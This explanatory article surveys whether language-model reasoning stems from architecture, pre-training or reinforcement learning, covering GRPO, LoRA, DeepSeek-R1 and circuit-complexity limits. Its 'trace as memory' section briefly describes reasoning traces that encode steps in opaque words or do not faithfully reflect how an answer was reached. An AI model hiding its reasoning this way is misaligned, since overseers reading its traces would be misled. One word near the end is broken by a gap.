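# Whether step-by-step reasoning in language models comes from architecture, scale or training

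## What reasoning models are and what could explain them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Researchers call these written steps a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. On competition mathematics, programming and science questions, reasoning models solve far more problems than models that answer immediately. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) treats the training that produces reasoning models as a routine part of building a modern language model. Written reasoning is now standard in the leading systems.

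Researchers disagree about where language models get the ability to reason step by step. Some point to the design of the network, some to the size and content of its initial training data, and some to later training on worked solutions or with rewards for correct answers. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they mean different things by the "source" of an ability.

### Tokens, layers and weights

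A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Repeating these steps produces a whole essay or proof.

Each run, called a forward pass, takes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large matrices of numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention layers also combine information from earlier tokens. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, but a model can do more computation by writing a trace before it answers. A model that writes 5,000 tokens before its answer runs the stack 5,000 times, and each token becomes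 input to later passes, so they can use the intermediate results it has written.

### How developers train a model

The weights start out random. In pre-training, developers run the network over a large body of text and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The result of pre-training is a base model. It continues text fluently, but developers have not yet tuned it to follow instructions or reason at length.

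Many developers then add a stage of mid-training, which keeps the same next-token objective but switches to narrower, higher-quality text. For example, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model with 1.3 billion weights solved 2.9% of a set of school word problems after training on 400 billion tokens of general text, and 19.1% after a further 150 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses chosen examples, each a question $x$ paired with a response $y$. Morris and colleagues write its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

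$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ of the response, given the question and the response so far. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.99 adds 0.01. Training therefore presses hardest on the tokens the model finds least likely. When the responses are reasoning traces from another, usually stronger, model, the procedure is a form of distillation.

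Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. The model samples its own answers to a question, and an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the program the model wrote against a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and answer $i$ receives the advantage

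$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model samples four answers and one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (The published formula also allows the other common definition of standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ and gives 1.5 and −0.5.) If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get only 0.58, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in any clumsy or mistaken step on the way to a correct result.

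If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Practical versions of GRPO also limit how far a single update can move the probabilities, and many add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

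*DeepSeekMath* puts SFT and GRPO into one formula. Both methods adjust the weights along the gradient of the log-probability of some text, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from outside the model and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model generates the text and the coefficient depends on the advantage. SFT can therefore push a model toward text it would almost never have written, whereas RLVR depends on the model happening to write something worth rewarding. Much of the argument over whether RLVR can teach anything new starts from this difference.

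### Training a small number of weights

Either method can update all the weights or only a few. The usual way to update a few is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a trainable correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{in}}$, then $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, where the rank $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. The correction has $r(d_{\text{out}} + d_{\text{in}})$ trainable parameters, while the full matrix has $d_{\text{out}} d_{\text{in}}$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8 as typical. At those sizes, the correction has 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% of the full matrix's 16.8 million.

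Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. With rank-4 corrections to two kinds of attention matrix, the file of changed weights shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA began as a way to save memory and storage. Researchers now also use it to put a bound on how much reasoning training had to add, by finding the smallest correction that turns a base model into a reasoning model.

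### How researchers measure reasoning

Studies of reasoning models often use three mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K contains several thousand school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. AIME is an American invitational competition for strong high-school students, in which every answer is a whole number.

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Morris and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 13.3% before training and 40.0% after full fine-tuning, which correspond to 4 and 12 problems. If a model had an even chance on every problem, its score would vary by about nine points (one standard deviation) from luck alone. Gaps of a few points on AIME therefore deserve little weight unless the researchers averaged over many samples per problem,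 and even then 30 problems are still a small selection.

The plainest score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. For each problem they sample $n \ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

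$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. In the earlier case of four samples with one correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The tempting shortcut $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 0.44 for the second figure, and it comes out too low on average.

The two scores can differ widely. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 200 samples, its pass@1 is 0.01 and its pass@100 is 0.75, so it rarely solves the problem in one attempt but usually solves it at least once in 100. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k at large $k$ to estimate the limits of what a model can solve. The measure assumes someone already knows which of the $k$ answers is right, so it describes potential more than usefulness.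 In mathematics, a large $k$ also gives a model more chances to reach the right answer through a wrong argument, which is why Yue and colleagues also read some of the traces by hand.

### From scratchpads to DeepSeek-R1

The idea of having a model write out its working is older than reasoning models. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed language models' poor arithmetic partly to the fixed number of layers in a forward pass. They trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote 9 + 7 as 6 with a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 as 8, and then the sum. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models with a scratchpad had some success with nine- and ten-digit sums, while models that answered directly failed completely.

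Weeks later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without further training. They put eight worked examples before the question, and the model imitated their format. On GSM8K this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion weights. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. The reasoning also had to come before the answer. When the prompt asked for the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, the model did about as well as with no reasoning.

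OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, produced much longer reasoning traces than earlier models and was trained specifically to do so. In *Towards Reasoning Era*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) distinguish the long chains of such models from the short ones of 2022. In a short chain, the model goes straight from one step to the next, while in a long one it takes many more steps, tries alternatives, and goes back to check and revise earlier work. Chen, Qin and colleagues see the change as gradual, since earlier systems had some of these features without the others.

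OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. DeepSeek was far more open about R1, which it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes R1-Zero, an experiment that applied RLVR to DeepSeek-V3-Base with no SFT beforehand. The team sampled 16 answers per question and rewarded only correctness and a simple format that separates the reasoning from the answer. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team built R1 in four further stages and published scores for the model at the end of each.

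| Model | Training that produced it | AIME 2024, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR on DeepSeek-V3-Base | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | SFT of DeepSeek-V3-Base on a small "cold-start" set of readable traces | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | RLVR on Dev1, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | Fresh SFT of DeepSeek-V3-Base on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3, for reasoning and for general helpfulness and safety | 79.8% |

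The cold-start traces came from R1-Zero. The team kept those with correct answers and had people and another DeepSeek model rewrite them in a natural style. DeepSeek reports thousands of these examples, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a figure above 100,000. For Dev3, the team sampled many answers from Dev2, kept the correct ones (about 600,000), and added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions and other general tasks.

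*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the pipeline's large second round of SFT began again from the base model and discarded the weights of Dev1 and Dev2. Dev3 had therefore never gone through reinforcement learning, yet it matched R1-Zero on AIME by imitating traces from a model that had. DeepSeek also compared distillation with RLVR on smaller models. Other developers soon copied the recipe, including Alibaba for its larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi for MiMo 7B.

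### What "source" can mean

The R1 family shows why the question "where does the reasoning come from?" can have several correct answers. One meaning of "source" is whatever makes the ability possible. R1-Zero, for example, could not have solved long problems if its network had no way to carry intermediate results from token to token. But a necessary condition like this does not explain why one model reasons better than another if both models meet it.

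"Source" can also mean whatever accounts for the difference between two given models. DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero have the same architecture and pre-training, so the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is due to RLVR. That answer is specific to this pair. If two models had different pre-training but identical RLVR, it would be equally correct to attribute the difference between them to pre-training. Most experiments in this field are comparisons, and each can show only the effect of what it varied.

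The remaining meaning concerns where the model learned the information it uses. R1-Zero's rewards indicated which answers were right but contained no algebra. The journal version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, says in its supplement that the pre-training data held a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore a significant volume of reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In this sense, much of what RLVR brought out may come from pre-training. Dev3 is one step further from that source, because it learned from 600,000 traces written by an RLVR-trained model. Researchers who attribute R1's reasoning to reinforcement learning and those who attribute it to pre-training may be answering different questions.

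Reasoning behaviour is also distinct from reasoning ability. Behaviour is what the trace looks like, such as its length, checks and changes of direction, while ability is the range of problems the model gets right. During R1-Zero's training the two rose together, and the count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" grew five- to sevenfold, though researchers dispute whether that habit began in this stage or earlier. But a model can show the behaviour without the ability. Wei and colleagues found that their smaller models, given the same eight examples, wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense, and scored lower than when they answered directly. Longer traces aren't reliably better either. Chen, Qin and colleagues describe studies in which accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls, and others that find no clear relation. Making a model write "wait" more often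 therefore changes its behaviour, but pass@1 and pass@k are needed to test whether its ability has changed.

The claim that reasoning "comes from the training parameters" is also ambiguous. "Training parameters" can mean the learned weights, as when LoRA trains 65,536 parameters, or the settings people choose for a training run, such as the learning rate, the number of answers per question or the maximum length of an answer. Settings can matter a good deal. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's length limit to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, accuracy and trace length both jumped, although the number of weights stayed the same.

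### Three views

One view is that architecture matters most. A model with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps per token, so the network's design, including how it allows results to be used in further computation, determines which problems the model can solve at all.

Another view attributes step-by-step reasoning to pre-training and scale. On this view, a large enough model learns reasoning procedures from the mathematics, code and arguments in its pre-training data, and later training mostly brings out that existing ability.

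On the third view, models learn to reason in post-training, through RLVR and SFT on reasoning traces. The base model supplies language and knowledge, and post-training teaches it to combine them into long, self-correcting solutions that it could not produce before.

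## The view that architecture decides what a model can work out

A language model has a fixed number of layers in each forward pass. Each layer can do a lot of computation because it processes every position in the text at once. But some problems take many small steps that each depend on the result of the one before, and more parallel computation doesn't help with those. On the architectural view, a model that answers immediately has too few layers for such problems, however it was trained, and writing out its reasoning gives it the sequential steps it lacks.

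### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. The model receives a list of $n$ swaps (positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, and so on) and has to give the final order. A person would work down the list, changing the row from ABCDE to BACDE, then BECDA, then CEBDA, then CDBEA.

In a single forward pass, the network has the whole list at once but only a fixed number of layers to process it. With two cups this would be easy, because the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a network can count the swaps in any order. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found that a one-layer transformer could solve this odd-or-even problem. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and the result depends on the sequence of the swaps. Three or four cups still allow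 a more complicated shortcut, but nobody knows one for five.

The network could partly shorten the work by merging the swaps in pairs. It could combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while also combining 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, then merge those results in pairs until only one rearrangement is left. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed, so any given network that uses this method will fail on a long enough list.

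If the model writes the order of the cups after each swap, it needs only the order it has just written and the next swap on the list to work out the new order. For example, it gets BECDA by applying the second swap to BACDE. A few layers can do this, and the step is no harder at the thousandth swap than at the second.

Within a single pass through a transformer, information only moves up through the layers. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed at the same position or earlier ones, but nothing from layer 50. Writing helps because each token the model writes feeds a result from the top layer back in at the bottom. A 60-layer network that answers immediately can therefore carry out a chain of at most 60 dependent layer steps, but with a trace of 1,000 tokens the chain can be about 60,000 steps long.

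### Why a single pass stays within TC0

Researchers prove limits of this kind by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that takes in bits and produces an answer bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth therefore measures how many operations must happen one after another. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every length $n$ requires a family of circuits, one for each $n$.

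TC0 is the class of problems that circuit families can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means that the same limit on depth applies whether the input has ten bits or ten million. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and a threshold gate called MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Every gate except NOT can have any number of inputs.

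The class NC1 allows gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$. Merging swaps in pairs needs exactly that, so the cup problem lies in NC1. It is also NC1-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard as any other problem in the class. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track five cups, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. The classes that matter here line up as

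$$\mathsf{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{P}$$

where AC0 is TC0 without the MAJORITY gate, L contains the problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0. Nearly all of them believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

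The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sketches the proof that a transformer without a trace stays inside TC0. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, then joins the circuits for all the layers. The number of layers doesn't depend on $n$, so neither does the total depth. The circuits need MAJORITY gates because attention averages over as many as $n$ positions, and AND, OR and NOT gates alone cannot add up $n$ numbers in constant depth.

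This result holds for every possible setting of the weights, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no amount of data or reward can produce a transformer that tracks five cups through lists of every length in one pass. Some evidence suggests a similar limit in practice. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 did worse as the chain of dependent steps in a problem got longer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because small errors that accumulate from step to step would produce the same pattern.

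### What traces of different lengths add

Merrill and Sabharwal write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the set of problems that some transformer can solve if it writes $t(n)$ tokens before its answer. They prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side concerns Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols. If such a machine can do a task in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can do it by writing $t(n)$ tokens. The right side means that a transformer can do nothing that needs much more memory than the length of its trace. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a time limit of roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps.

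In the proof of the left side, each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The network has nowhere to store the tape, so it has to work out which symbol is under the head. It adds up the moves so far to find the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

The matching is the hard part, because attention produces averages instead of counts. A count of 3 comes out as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/50 at position 50. Merrill and Sabharwal get round this with a function they call the layer-norm hash:

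$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y)}{\sqrt{2(x^2 + y^2)}}$$

The network applies it to the pair (3/10, 1/10) at one position and (3/50, 1/50) at the other. Both pairs point in the same direction, so the outputs are identical. The dot product of two such outputs is 1 only when the two counts are equal.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result with circuits. For any circuit of $T$ gates, some transformer can compute its answer by writing $T$ tokens. The transformer can write the value of one gate at a time and look up the earlier values each new gate needs, so the circuit's depth no longer matters.

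| Trace length for an input of $n$ tokens | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No trace | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything a finite automaton can do, including the five cups |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Also whether a route leads from one node of a directed graph to another |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

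Logarithmic traces add little because few are possible. If a model writes 10 tokens and each is a 0 or a 1, there are 1,024 possible traces. For an input of about 1,000 tokens, a constant-depth circuit can be large enough to test all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem puts such models in the larger class L, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give the tighter bound of TC0.

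A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state once for each symbol it reads. The cup problem is an automaton with 120 states. Linear traces can reproduce any such machine, but they can't carry out computations that need more than roughly quadratic time. Parsing text by an arbitrary context-free grammar, the kind of nested rules that define programming languages, may need more. The fastest parsing method that Merrill and Sabharwal cite takes as long as multiplying two matrices. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that matrix multiplication takes about $n^{2.25}$ steps, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discusses in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

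In theory, a transformer whose number of reasoning steps can grow polynomially with the length of its input can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for that many steps would probably be impractical.

Many short traces can't always make up for one long one. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, study a puzzle in which a starting node is connected to one of two targets, and the model has to say which. Assuming that TC0 does not contain all of L, they prove that a single trace of polynomial length can solve the puzzle, while a majority vote over polynomially many traces of constant length does barely better than chance. The vote fails because a constant-depth circuit could generate all the short traces and count the votes.

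Mirtaheri and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which each step of a trace looks up the neighbours of one node. If the graph is two separate paths of 20 edges, 19 lookups always find the answer, while 9 or fewer give exactly even odds, which voting across many traces doesn't improve. When they ran a related puzzle on a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they again found a range in which a slightly shorter trace required many more votes to compensate.

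### Filler tokens

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC0 when it has enough numerical precision and polynomially many filler symbols, such as dots, are appended to its input. The result bears on whether longer traces help by running the network more times, because writing a row of dots would do that too.

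Reaching all of TC0 is a gain because attention compares positions in pairs, which allows about $n^2$ comparisons at a time, and some problems in TC0 need more. For example, a network could find out whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero by checking all 161,700 triples at once, but it would need extra positions to do so, which filler tokens provide. Svete and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such padding improved accuracy on a variety of tasks.

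But filler tokens don't let the model take more steps in sequence. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Adding a thousand dots after the list of swaps would still leave the model with 60 dependent layer steps. Svete and colleagues get beyond TC0 only by letting the depth grow with the input, as looped models do.

### What the theorems assume

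These results depend on how many bits the network uses for each number. Li and colleagues show that with a constant number of bits, a transformer without a trace can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class than TC0. The limit is TC0 when the number of bits grows in proportion to $\log n$. Real models use 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length, so strictly speaking the tighter limit applies to them. Theorists mostly prefer logarithmic precision because a network needs about $\log n$ bits to tell $n$ positions apart. For a million positions, 20 bits are enough.

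Uniformity also matters. A result is uniform if one network handles inputs of every length, or if a simple procedure can build the network for each length. Without this condition, a separate network for each length could have the right answer built in, even for a problem that no program can solve in general. Svete and colleagues give the example of an input of $N$ ones, where the task is to say whether the $N$th computer program ever stops. Li and colleagues' circuit theorem allows a different network for each length, so the class it gives for polynomial traces is somewhat larger than P. Merrill and Sabharwal's result for P is closer to real models, which have one set of weights.

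Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use idealised attention that averages over only the best-matching positions, and a small change to how the network normalises its numbers. The upper limits on what transformers can do hold without these changes.

The largest assumption is that TC0 and NC1 differ. A proof of this would also show that TC0 differs from P, since P contains NC1, but Kolaitis and Sengupta report that whether TC0 equals P was still open in August 2026. *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, an entry in an online list of open problems dated the same month, gives one reason for the lack of progress. TC0 seems to contain functions whose outputs no efficient test can tell from random ones. Most familiar methods of proving that a class is weak would yield such a test, so those methods can't work on TC0 if none exists.

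In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which separ

s two classes of algebraic circuits (circuits that add and multiply numbers). Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 24 November 2026) explains that the result doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional classes such as TC0 and NC1. So the separation of TC0 from NC1 appears to have still been unproved in late November 2026, though it may be proved soon. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP, a much more famous problem, now seemed "not far".

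The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ could also be false. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that the matrix multiplication exponent was 2, and it turned out to be 9/4. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the five-cup problem would have a constant-depth shortcut, and the case for traces would have to rest on harder problems in P.

### The trace as memory

On this view of architecture, the trace works as a kind of memory. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, develop the idea and separate two things that are easy to run together. "Reasoning tokens" are the symbols the model writes and then uses as input. "Reasoning text" is what the same symbols mean to someone who reads them as English. A forward pass keeps no state of its own for the next one, so whatever one pass contributes to later ones has to go through the tokens. (Software usually stores some intermediate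 results to save time, but it could recompute them all from the text so far.)

A trace can serve as memory without being a faithful explanation of how the model got its answer. In the cup problem, a model might use an unrelated word for each of the 120 orders, writing "harbour" for BACDE and "violin" for BECDA. This would work as well as writing out the letters, but a reader would learn nothing from it. A model could also write sensible sentences that play no part in producing the answer. Levy and colleagues point to experiments in which the reasoning text was not a faithful account.

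Li and colleagues mention findings that fit this view. Models improve when the prompt only tells them to think step by step, and they improve even when the worked examples in the prompt contain wrong steps. They take this to mean that the form of a trace may matter as much as its content. The content can still matter, because the wrong steps belonged to other questions and the model had to write its own trace for the question it was asked. If that trace gave the wrong order of cups, the next step would start from that error.

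### What a network could do and what training produces

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist for each problem in P, but their theorem doesn't show how to find them. It applies equally to a transformer with random weights, which has the same architecture as a trained one but can't solve these problems.

Some of the constructions would not run on ordinary hardware. To tell a count of 1,000 from a count of 1,001, the layer-norm hash has to distinguish a dot product of 1 from one that is smaller by about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, and 32-bit numbers are not nearly precise enough for that. A trained model that keeps its place in a long list must do so some other way.

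Experiments with small models show that training can find solutions, given the right data. Li and colleagues trained transformers on synthetic examples of permutation composition, which is the general form of the cup problem, and of two other tasks that probably need serial computation. Models trained without traces needed a great many layers or failed, while those trained with traces succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers. But the traces supplied correct intermediate steps, so training didn't have to find the strategy of writing down the current order.

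The choice of steps in the training traces can decide whether training works. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on their graph puzzle with several kinds of trace. One kind gave only the shortest path from the start to the target. Another recorded a whole search, listing nodes in the order it reached them. Both lead to the right answer, but models trained on the shortest paths barely did better than guessing. This is probably because a shortest path leaves out the search that found it, so the model has to pick the right branch at every junction without first exploring the alternatives.

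This fits what earlier researchers called the "globality barrier", the idea that transformers can efficiently learn a trace only if each step depends on a few earlier items. A trace meets that condition if it gives the cups' order after every swap, but not if it gives the order only after every hundredth. The architecture does not determine which kind of trace a model produces.

The theorems also concern lists of unlimited length, but models fail even on short ones. In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026) tested the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights. Only the Think version writes a long reasoning trace before answering. In one task, the model had to follow a series of swaps among variables and then look up the matching planet in a table. The Instruct version scored close to chance at every size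 tested, even with four swaps and a four-row table, where the Think version got about 95% right.

Four swaps require at most four dependent steps, which should fit easily into a network of this size, so the limits of TC0 can't explain why the Instruct version failed. Its training seems never to have produced weights that follow swaps in a single pass, although such weights probably exist.

With 32 swaps and a 32-row table, the Think version, by contrast, increasingly ran out of tokens before it gave an answer. Rawat and colleagues found that most failed traces in their tests seemed to be stuck in repetitive loops. In theory, a trace whose length is proportional to the number of swaps is enough for a problem like this, and the model had room to write one but often didn't. Rawat and colleagues consider their results consistent with the memory account, but say they tested it only indirectly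 because they didn't compare ordinary traces with compressed ones.

The two versions of OLMo 3 have the same layers, so the same theorems apply to both. The same is true of DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero. The architectural argument explains why a good trace would help any of these four models. But only two of them write good traces, and the explanation for that has to come from how their developers trained them.

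## The view that pre-training and scale supply the ability

On this view, a language model learns to reason during pre-training, which is usually the longest stage of its training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various methods developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. For R1-Zero, this would mean that reinforcement learning brought out ways of solving problems that DeepSeek-V3-Base had already learned.

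### Prompting and the dispute over emergence

The earliest evidence came from prompts. Wei and colleagues raised the largest models' scores without further training by including eight worked examples in the prompt. Later in 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues) replaced the examples with the words "Let's think step by step". This raised the share of GSM8K problems solved by Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 12.5% to 43.0%. PaLM was a base model and the instruction contains no mathematics, so PaLM must have learned how to carry out the steps in pre-training.

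Again, the gains came mainly in the largest models. Researchers called this pattern emergence, meaning that an ability seems absent in small models and then appears abruptly above a certain size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected that the abruptness can come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and an answer counts only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 50% in a small model to 80% in a larger one and 95% in the largest, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden jump even though the accuracy of each step improved gradually. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a metric that gives partial credit, the improvement looked smooth.

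This objection addresses the shape of the curve, but it doesn't by itself explain why Wei and colleagues' small models did worse with a trace than without one under the same metric. Similar arithmetic suggests a reason. If a model gets 15% of ten-step problems right by answering immediately, writing out the steps helps only if it gets each step right more than about 83% of the time. Models below that level would do worse with a trace and models above it would do better, even if they improved gradually as they grew. Scale would then make single steps more reliable, and the apparent threshold would be the point at which they become reliable enough to chain together.

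### Why ordinary text could teach reasoning

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose that predicting the next word teaches a model to work through problems because of how text is organised. A document usually covers a few closely related things. In their example, Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France typically doesn't mention the capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital may do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because each step then needs only facts that appear together in the training data.

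The same point holds for probabilities. Suppose that there is a storm warning on half of all days. The ferry to an island stops running on 90% of days with a warning and 10% of days without one. The island's shop runs out of milk on 80% of days without a ferry and 20% of days with one. Some documents mention warnings and ferries, others mention ferries and milk, and none mentions warnings and milk. With $A$ for the warning, $B$ for the ferry and $C$ for the milk, the chance that the shop runs out after a warning is

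$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The model has seen no examples of warnings and milk together, so when it answers directly, it tends to give the overall rate at which the shop runs out, which is 50%. If it first writes whether the ferry is running, it can use what it learned from both kinds of document. A single trace contains one guess about the ferry, so its estimate is either 0.8 or 0.2, but the average over many traces approaches 0.74.

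Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for chains of any length, in which the model has seen only neighbouring variables together. They assume that training pulls every probability somewhat towards even odds. If each learned probability in the ferry example were a weighted average of the true probability (80%) and even odds (20%), the chained estimate would be 0.65, still closer to the true value of 0.74 than the direct estimate of 0.5. But the effect compounds, and after ten such links only 11% of the true signal would remain, so long chains need very accurate local knowledge.

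To test the idea, Prystawski and colleagues generated artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 random links through which some variables influence others. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples from each world. Each sample listed the values of a cluster of neighbouring variables in random order. The researchers then tested the model on pairs of variables that strongly affect each other but had never appeared in the same sample.

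The model estimated these unseen relationships much better if it generated other variables before the target. It could choose those variables itself, and did about as well with them as with an ideal set. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help. Intermediate steps also helped little when each sample showed nearly all the variables, or when the clusters came from the links of a different world. In the latter case, the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, so the model had no reliable steps to chain.

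Local data also made learning faster. A model trained on it came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens when it used intermediate steps. A model that saw nearly every variable in every sample, including the test pairs together, needed more than three times as much training to do as well by direct prediction.

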